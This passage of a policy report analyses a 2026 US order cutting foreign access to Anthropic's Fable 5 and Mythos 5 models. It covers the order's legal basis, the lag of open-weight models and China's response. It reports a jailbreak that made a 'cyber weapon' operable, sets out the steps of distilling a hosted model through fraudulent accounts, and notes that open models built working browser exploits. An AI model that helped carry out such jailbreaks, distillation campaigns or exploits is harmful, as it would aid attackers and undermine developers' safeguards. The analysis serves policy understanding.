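Sanctions law covers services more broadly than export law does, and the Treasury already uses it to ban some cloud services for Russia. But sanctions law protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and it has no direct equivalent of the letter Lutnick used. The Harvard essay concludes that none of these laws squarely supports the order.

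Rozenshtein more generously calls the authority plausible. The two views can be reconciled by considering how much of the order each argument would support. An order limited to weights or specified attack tools could probably have survived. The order Lutnick sent depended on treating access itself as an export, which is the weakest of the three positions. That position is especially weak for foreigners inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code.

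Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never rule on it.

BIS took a more cautious approach in its November rule, which regulates chips rather than their rental. It would have had less need for this indirect approach if it were confident that using a remotely hosted model is an export.

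### The government's reason

The administration explained itself mostly through officials speaking to the press. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" operable. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

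Anthropic, by contrast, says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It called the order a misunderstanding. Reuters' source says the administration approached the company on the same Friday as the letter. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had at most a few hours to refuse anything. The four House members asked Lutnick when the department first raised its concerns and whether it gave Anthropic a chance to address them, because the fairness of the order depends heavily on the answers.

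A jailbreak of Fable 5 also can't fully explain the order, because the order covered Mythos 5 too. Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners, who didn't need to jailbreak it because it already had fewer safeguards. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would explain why the order included Mythos, but the report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

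Asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted the decision, Kessler told Congress that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he referred them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center have tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

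### Other models could do the same

The most damaging objection is that most of what the order withheld was still available from other models. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code. The order covered none of these models, and Washington couldn't have cut off access to Moonshot's model with an order to an American company.

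Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some outside evidence supports it. Cody cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in one attempt out of ten. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview had succeeded more often on the same test, so GPT-5.5 was a usable but weaker substitute.

The objection is strong against the evidence that Amazon supplied but weaker against the broader fear that worse bypasses would follow the first. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, and it expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official who shared that fear could have wanted the model switched off until the safeguards improved. But that would have been a reason to switch it off for Americans too, since an American criminal could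 use the same bypass.

### The cost to defenders

Repairing a flaw, like exploiting it, starts with finding it, so the shutdown took a tool away from people who protect software. More than 80 security experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter that weekend asking the government to lift the restrictions. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* later put the number at more than 120. CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, also judged that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders, although the government meant it to stop attackers.

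No public measure of the damage exists. Mythos 5 became unavailable three days after its release, and some American organizations could use it again two weeks later. Probably few of them had come to depend on it in those three days. The harm to trust may have been larger, because any company now had to consider that a model it built its defenses around could become unavailable on a Friday evening.

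In the 1990s, Washington tried to restrict the export of strong encryption, but gave up much of the effort once it was clear that nobody could contain published mathematics. Cody sees a lesson for AI, arguing that a trained model is likewise a file that anyone can send abroad in seconds. This is true of open-weight and stolen models, but not of hosted ones. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide within hours in June 2026, which is good evidence that a hosted model can be withheld, although the government failed to withhold it from foreigners alone.

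### No public process

Critics with very different views agreed that the government had no proper procedure for such a decision. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that the White House chose voluntary review and disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days before the letter, then used "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the United States has no trusted, standard way to evaluate a model's risks and no proportionate remedies for those it finds.

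The government could have chosen a smaller remedy, such as setting a deadline for a fix or asking Anthropic to turn off Fable 5's answers to security questions until it had one. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to build a classifier against the reported technique. Sacks says the government did ask for a fix first, which is another reason the missing record of that Friday matters.

Hoefer worries more about the precedents that such decisions set. Officials often have to act before anyone has written rules for a new technology, but their decisions can add up to a system that nobody designed. This decision gives other developers little guidance because Lutnick never published the threshold that Fable 5 had crossed or the test it later passed. A company with a similar model can't tell whether it will face the same action.

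### What Congress and BIS could change

The Remote Access Security Act would fill the largest legal gap if the Senate passed it, because the government would no longer have to argue that answering a user's question counts as releasing the model. Until then, the pending bill weakens the legal case for the June order, as it does for the November rule.

It would not supply the missing procedure, because BIS could still act by private letter without publishing a standard or its evidence. It also would not clearly support an order as broad as the one in June. Its supporters describe it as a way to restrict foreign adversaries, and that purpose is a poor basis for cutting off a Canadian employee of an American company.

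BIS could tell developers in advance which models raise concern, without needing Congress to act. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish the relevant technical features under a holding category in the control list, meant for new technologies that have no entry yet. So far BIS has instead cut back the list, deleting its only entry for model weights in November, as Morrison Foerster reports. Kessler told Congress in July that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected the government to write more rules on releases.

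Anthropic wants the government to have this power under a law. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favoritism. That condition followed a dispute with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the June order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. His reaction doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but a published standard would have made that suspicion much easier to test.

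## How rivals replace or copy a model they cannot use

A user banned from a hosted model loses whatever advantage it had over the best model still available to them. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers could move to other American models. If the US government had blocked foreigners from using those too, foreign customers would have had to turn to open-weight models. Nobody can withdraw these models, and most of the best ones come from China. A rival AI developer, by contrast, loses the chance to train its own model on the banned model's answers.

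### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure how far, in time, open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers do not release the weights. They find the first closed model that scored at least as well as a given open-weight model and count the days between the two releases. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. On December 3, Kimi was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

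The lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears, so launch-day figures usually understate it. Those figures also vary by model, with Kimi K3 95 days behind when its weights were released, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 and 71 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

Epoch AI instead averages the lag over time. In May 2026 it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its own index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, though Mozilla campaigns for open models.

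The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds larger gaps. In April, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. The Decoder, which suspects CAISI of a political agenda, reports in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that DeepSeek considered the model roughly equal to much newer American ones. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's new model matched one that OpenAI had released six months earlier.

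Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, which can also end up in its training data by accident. An estimate of four months therefore probably understates the lag of open-weight models on work that doesn't resemble a well-known test.

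A lag in months also doesn't measure how much better the banned model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that on June 17, with Fable 5 switched off, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index, level with an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5 scored 60. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that Kimi K3 is at least four months behind and most likely about six. He adds that the lag is shorter than it used to be, but that more now happens in each month.

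### The gap depends on the task

The best evidence on individual skills concerns hacking, because governments test for it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested models on 70 short exercises and several simulated networks that they had to break into step by step. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects results on hacking and on reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

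| Task | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking exercises (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Hacking, several tests combined (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | Best available | About 7 months |
| Tasks ranked by length (Mozilla) | Best available | 4.4 months |

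Open-weight models seem to have more trouble with long tasks than short ones. In the 32-step network attack that GPT-5.5 had once completed, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also tested fewer networks than short exercises, so it treats this result as weaker evidence.

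In everyday work the gap is often small. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that Mozilla found open-weight models at or near parity in coding, following instructions and general knowledge, but behind in reasoning, finding things in long documents and complex autonomous work. The gap in a given subject also varies from model to model. CAISI found V4 Pro almost level with the best American models only in math, but Kimi K3, released three months later, was far behind them in that subject.

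Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, an exercise that both models always solved cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. Other companies that host GLM-5.2 may charge different prices. Some users would accept a slightly worse model at that price even if they were not banned from using the better one.

### How distillation works

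Rivals can also use a hosted model to improve their own. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher):

1. The developer gathers questions of the kind it wants its model to handle, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with as much of the reasoning as the teacher shows.
3. It throws out bad answers. For code it can run the program, and for math it can compare the result with a known solution.
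4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers piece by piece, just as a model in ordinary training learns to predict text from the web.

The developer can also have the teacher compare two of the student's answers, and then train the student towards whichever one the teacher rates higher. None of this is improper in itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

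Distillation works very well for reasoning. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described training an Alibaba Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked answers from R1. The distilled model scored 72.6% on an American competition math exam, close to R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to train another Qwen model of the same size, rewarding it for correct answers to problems. That model scored only 47%, so distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning for a model of this size.

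Copying can also take very little data. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked answers from Google's Gemini. Its score on the same exam rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they made it think for longer. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours.

But those seven hours followed a far larger training run. Alibaba had trained models of that generation on up to 18 trillion tokens. For a model with 32 billion weights, that takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 2.5 million hours on an H100 at 40% utilization. Training on Gemini's answers mostly improved how the student model used knowledge it already had. A developer with neither the chips to train a good student model nor a good open-weight model to start from would gain little from the answers of even the best teacher model.

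Broad knowledge transfers badly, since even a million answers contain only a small part of the teacher model's knowledge. An older experiment, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023), trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned to imitate ChatGPT's style, and human graders rated about 70% of their answers as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models improved little or not at all on tests of factual knowledge. Anthropic argues that distilled models are also unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. This is plausible, because a developer collecting useful answers has no reason to collect refusals.

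### What Anthropic, OpenAI and the US agencies allege

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026) gives the breakdown:

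| Developer | Exchanges | What they targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use and coding |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools |

DeepSeek, the company that Americans most often accuse of copying, accounts for less than 1% of the total.

In September Anthropic made a larger accusation against seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi. One Alibaba campaign involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The same month the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun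 and Zhipu, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

The three companies accused in February had not answered a request for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. The Chinese government has rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if Washington uses the claims to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

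Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on other people's books and articles without permission. Some American developers learn from Chinese models, too. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. That case differs from the alleged campaigns because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights, while Anthropic doesn't allow any use from China.

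### How much distillation explains

The volumes are large for a customer account but small compared with the data used to train a model. If the average exchange is 2,000 tokens long, 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Alibaba's 151 million would contain about 300 billion, or 2%. Both figures could be too low, because coding sessions can be many times longer than 2,000 tokens. A cluster the size of INF Tech's in Indonesia could train a model like V3 on 32 billion tokens in about an hour, compared with 18 days for all of V3's original training data.

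The small share can still have a large effect, as the 1,000 questions from Gemini showed, but the Chinese developers had to build the rest of the model themselves. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, calls the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", though the company can't quantify them precisely. He also says that advanced chips still "very much matter". EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic has measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The published numbers don't fully support the agencies' phrase about "the core".

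Kimi K3's uneven results are a second kind of evidence of possible distillation. Moonshot's model came close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, found it significantly worse at hacking than the latest closed models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that its weaknesses in hacking and math could be signs of distillation. This makes some sense for hacking, because Fable 5's filters block hacking answers, leaving few for a model trained on its outputs to learn from. But a company that put most of its effort into coding and well-known benchmarks could get similar results without distillation.

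Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3's performance but is "nothing close to the whole story". He notes that the model has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model, and that its provisional score on Epoch's index exactly matches the trend for Chinese models. Its size is a good alternative explanation for its performance. The trend is a weaker one, because if Chinese developers have been distilling since late 2024, as the agencies say, the trend already includes the effect of distillation.

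The simplest explanation for Zhipu's success, given in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), is that the company is very good at its work. Its researchers released their first GLM model in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Skill and copying can both contribute. The Institute for Progress says distillation is a large part of why the gap is so small. If distillation saves a skilled developer a couple of months, the Institute and Mowshowitz could both be right.

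### Washington's response

The US government first considered acting against the copies. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, according to The Decoder. Less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House hinted at sanctions and at banning American companies from using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026).

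American companies objected within days. Nvidia's Jensen Huang published an open letter against restricting open models, and Microsoft, IBM and Dell signed it. Google and OpenAI joined a day later, and 235 companies had signed by the end of that week. OpenAI had complained to Congress about distillation five months earlier. The two positions are consistent if OpenAI objects to how a rival trains a model, not to the model being free. Mozilla writes that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

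The September advisory was a milder step that asks American companies to defend themselves and does not penalize the accused. Companies have few legal remedies, because it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. @IT reports that developers therefore complain of terms-of-service violations, but a contract is hard to enforce against a company in Beijing. The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in the Senate, might not help much, because the alleged copying happened even though Anthropic already refused Chinese customers.

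### What three weeks deny, and what a permanent ban denies

Suppose that open-weight models trail by Mozilla's 4.4 months and that a government cuts a user off from every closed model. Mozilla calculates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Over the lag, it grows by a factor of:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

If the best closed model can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, the best open-weight model can complete half of those that take 12 ÷ 1.74 = 6.9 hours. A user cut off from the closed model for three weeks would have to postpone jobs of about 7 to 12 hours, split them up or do them by hand. A user whose jobs take three hours would lose almost nothing.

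Under a permanent ban, the user gets each new ability 4.4 months late, as long as the lag holds. After 5.5 months, closed models can handle 24-hour tasks and open-weight models can handle tasks of nearly 14 hours, which is more than the banned model could do on the day of the ban. A permanent ban on one named model therefore stops holding the user back within months. A ban that also covers every successor keeps the user behind, but the models available to the user still improve.

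The lag could change. Mozilla finds that open-weight models double their task length every 3.9 months and would catch up in about 11 months if current rates hold. Such forecasts have a poor record. Dborin predicted in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that open models would catch up on that date, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days that day.

#### The June order as a test

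The real cut-off in June was milder than this example because it covered only two models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available, so for nearly three weeks most users had to use a model released 47 days before Fable 5. Raschka's figures show that the first open-weight model better than Fable 5 was Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Even if the order had lasted, it could have kept that level of general ability from foreigners for at most about five months. Since December 1, they could also have got it from an American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo.

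A delay of that length may be valuable for defending against hacking. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. But trailing models can already do damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

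An open-weight replacement is also worse for anyone who has to run it on their own hardware. Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for serving Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top of Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Most users can avoid this by paying a company to host the model, but they then depend on a supplier again.

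Even a short ban can change what users choose afterwards. The security company Hacktron cites the risk of export controls as one reason for testing open-weight models (Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*). On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, use of leading Chinese models tripled in June while use of American ones rose by two-thirds, according to Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. The order can't be the only cause, because GLM-5.2 was also released that month.

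#### What developers lose

A short cut-off hurts a rival developer even less than it hurts a user, because the developer keeps the answers it has already collected. Fable 5 was open to the public for about 18 of the 37 days between its launch and Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3. If Mowshowitz is right that the copying for K3 drew largely on Fable, the order cut the time for collecting answers by about half, yet Moonshot still released the strongest open-weight model of the summer.

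Permanently losing the American models they distill from could matter much more to Chinese developers. If they would trail by eight months without distillation instead of four, stopping it would double the gap for everyone who relies on their models, including users whom no ban could reach directly. If distillation saves them only two weeks, stopping it would hardly be noticeable. Nobody has measured how much time it saves. The government would also have to enforce the ban across all American developers and against buyers who, Tom's Hardware reports, have been purchasing records of other people's conversations with the models.

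A ban on ordinary users reduces the American developer's revenue and may also hurt the quality of its models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. When a foreign customer moves to Kimi, the American developer loses that feedback as well as the subscription fee.

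## How China and dependent countries respond

China still needs American AI chips because it can't yet make enough of its own, but it can withhold minerals that American factories need. Tan says China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which the US defense industry relies. Countries that host data centers for Chinese tenants, or rent computing power and models from American companies, have nothing comparable to withhold. Most have so far promised to comply or asked for talks, and some are buying their own computing power.

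### Minerals and the 2025 truce

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, in retaliation for tighter chip controls. These materials go into semiconductors, satellites and weapons. China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium but mines only 36% of its antimony, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), so the ban was much harder to get around for gallium than for antimony.

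China's next steps had more to do with tariffs. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China began controlling exports of seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, in April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world.

Export controls became the issue again that September, when BIS changed how the Entity List works. Until then the list had restricted only the companies it named, so a listed company could often keep buying through a subsidiary. Under the new test, described in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the restrictions also covered any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies. If two listed companies held 30% and 25% of a third, the third company needed licences too, because their combined share was 55%.

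China responded in October 2025 with sweeping new restrictions on rare earths, which Tan notes were also partly a response to American tariffs. At the end of that month, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed that both governments would suspend their newest measures for a year. The truce is the clearest case so far of China getting the United States to suspend an export control, but the United States suspended only the ownership test and kept its controls on AI chips.

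### A threat in November, but no retaliation yet

On November 17, 2026, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of departing from what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington kept the remote-access rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, the ministry extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to January 27. General licensing requirements for these minerals still apply, and exports for US military use remain banned.

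Beijing had a good reason to hold back. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that Chinese officials blame the new curbs on divisions within the US administration and see Trump as their best hope of preventing more. New controls on rare earths would end the truce and probably that hope too.

The short extension also preserves the threat of a mineral cutoff. The tariff truce and the suspension of the rare-earth restrictions expire on January 10, and the suspension of the mineral ban expires on January 27. Both dates fall before February 17, when data centers that already serve Chinese companies need a US licence to continue. China can therefore see how BIS treats the first applications before deciding whether to cut off minerals. If it cuts them off in January, the reason may be hard to identify, because Washington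 also announced plans in late November for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

### Pressure to buy Chinese chips

The Chinese government also limits its companies' dependence on American chips by restricting what they may buy. Tan reports that Beijing has required technology companies to use more domestic chips and was considering limits on imports. It has since kept most of the H200s in Hong Kong out of the mainland, although the United States had licensed them.

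Tan suggests that renting chips abroad made this policy easier to sustain. A company that can use Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia has less need to import weaker ones. If that is right, the November rule makes the policy harder to sustain, and Beijing may soon let in many more H200s. If Beijing still keeps them out after Chinese developers lose their rented chips, it evidently cares more about building up Huawei than about the next generation of Chinese models.

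### China's draft controls on AI technology

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls of their own on AI. They published 40 additions to China's catalogue of controlled technologies, most of them aimed at parts of the AI industry. ChinaTalk (2026) counts 14 outright bans and 26 technologies that would need a licence. For large models, the licence would cover the weights, source code, architecture and training methods of any model that meets at least one of three tests:

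- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten by public evaluations of performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or some other measure.

No Chinese model was known to meet the first test when the draft came out. The largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models met the second test, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The third test could apply to almost any successful model, because rankings disagree and a high place in one might be enough.

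The first test uses the same number as the American control on model weights, which BIS deleted a month after Beijing published its draft.

#### What counts as an export

Like American officials, the ministries had difficulty deciding when someone exports a model. They haven't settled the question, but while the draft is pending, they require Chinese companies to register before selling the technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it abroad or letting a foreign company take control of its owner. The commerce ministry can add other cases later.

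The rule on foreign control follows from the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and the Chinese authorities reversed the deal after a security review. Under the new approach, they could require an export licence for such a sale even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

The draft does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API. ChinaTalk's account of closed models suggests this is because foreigners can use a hosted model without learning much about the technology behind it. BIS took much the same view of remote software until the June order. China also has a commercial reason not to restrict hosted models, because its developers earn money from foreign users.

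#### What happens to open-weight models

Open-weight models are harder to fit into this scheme, because publishing the weights gives foreigners nearly everything the controls are meant to protect. The draft exempts technology that is already public, but it is unclear how it applies to new releases. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing weights. Developers therefore have a reason to release their next models before the rules are final. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, less than three weeks after the announcement, so the interim system has not stopped open releases.

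A Chinese company that keeps its best model closed could face controls from both governments. To serve the model from Malaysia, it might need Beijing's permission to send the weights there, and the data center might need Washington's permission to run them on Nvidia chips. Serving foreign users from China would avoid both requirements, but it would use chips that Chinese companies are already short of.

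### What the host countries could lose

Malaysia has the most to lose in Southeast Asia from the November rule. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2%, or RM123.5 billion, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

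The Malaysian government nevertheless quickly decided to go along with Washington. "We will comply," the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on November 25. The government told operators not to serve Megaspeed or the six other companies that the United States had just blacklisted. A data center bill is due in parliament in 2027.

Malaysia agreed to comply before it knew how many Chinese tenants its data centres had. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, admitted that operators had not yet given his ministry details of their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An analyst quoted in the article explains that operators were never required to disclose this and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. The new disclosure requirement will cover only chips under US export controls, so it should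 produce roughly the information BIS wants.

Estimates of the damage differ widely:

- CIMB, a Malaysian bank, calculates that the curbs could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* gives the assumptions behind this "worst case", which are a six-month disruption to data centers and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction.
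- A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia may never be built.
- Between 32% and 63% of the region's data center capacity has links to China, according to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026).

The first two can both be right. The former manager says operators reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price and set aside half of it for Chinese clients. Giving up such reservations costs the economy much less than closing a working data center. But CIMB's figure isn't a worst case, because Chinese tenants might leave for good rather than for six months.

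Thailand's planned data centers are worth 750 billion baht, according to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026). Lenders there, like those in Malaysia, can't easily finance a data center when nobody knows whether its chips will arrive.

Indonesia has promised less than Malaysia. According to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*, its government is reviewing the rule, asking companies about its effects and offering "technical dialogue". The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026) reports that the country imported US$3.3 billion of semiconductors in the first seven months of 2026, but that figure includes ordinary chips as well as AI chips. An Indonesian researcher suggested using the import records to find out which data centers have the AI chips, which would help answer American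 suspicions.

Singapore is exposed through trade as well as data centers. In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, Chen cites reports that Singapore accounted for US$10.2 billion, or 22%, of Nvidia's sales in the quarter to July 2025. Chips billed in Singapore can go elsewhere, which is one of Washington's concerns. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. She also complained that Singapore's investigators had received very little help from the American server maker Supermicro in the Megaspeed case, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*.

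#### Brazil

Brazil is the only one of the five countries that Washington doesn't accuse of deliberately diverting chips. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA para chips* (2026) reports that the United States listed it because its data center industry is growing fast and Huawei runs cloud services there. The Brazilian government set up a task force and stressed that the rule is a licence requirement, not a ban. Officials have considered challenging the rule but weren't very worried in the first days, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*.

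Brazil's largest exposure to the controls is a data center complex for ByteDance in the northeast, which could cost up to US$39 billion, according to Veja's *Brasil pode virar polo global de data centers, projeta The Economist*. If the complex is used only to recommend videos to TikTok users, the exemption for recommender systems could free it from the limit on Chinese tenants, but shipments to Brazil would still need a licence.

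Brazilian software companies object most to the exemption for American buyers. If Amazon and a Brazilian cloud company order the same chips for São Paulo, only the Brazilian company's supplier has to wait for a licence. Their trade association, ABES, says this creates unequal competition and could hurt universities that need computing power. In Southeast Asia, an adviser to AI companies expects "delays of months" for new projects, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. He says the delays will affect customers who rent from American clouds less.

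### Why allies worry about American clouds and models

European governments' first concern about American clouds was privacy. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American investigators demand data that US companies store in Europe. In 2025, Europeans began to worry about losing access to the services. In May of that year, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court.

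The June 2026 order showed that a customer could lose a service without provoking Washington. A bank in Paris lost access to Fable 5 with no warning, and the order made no exception for allies. Storing data in Europe would not have helped the bank, because the order applied to the model and its users wherever the servers were.

Several allies had already begun to buy or build large computing systems:

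| Where | Project | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Up to five "AI gigafactories" | About 100,000 advanced chips each | Announced 2025 |
| Germany | JUPITER supercomputer | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips | Opened September 2025 |
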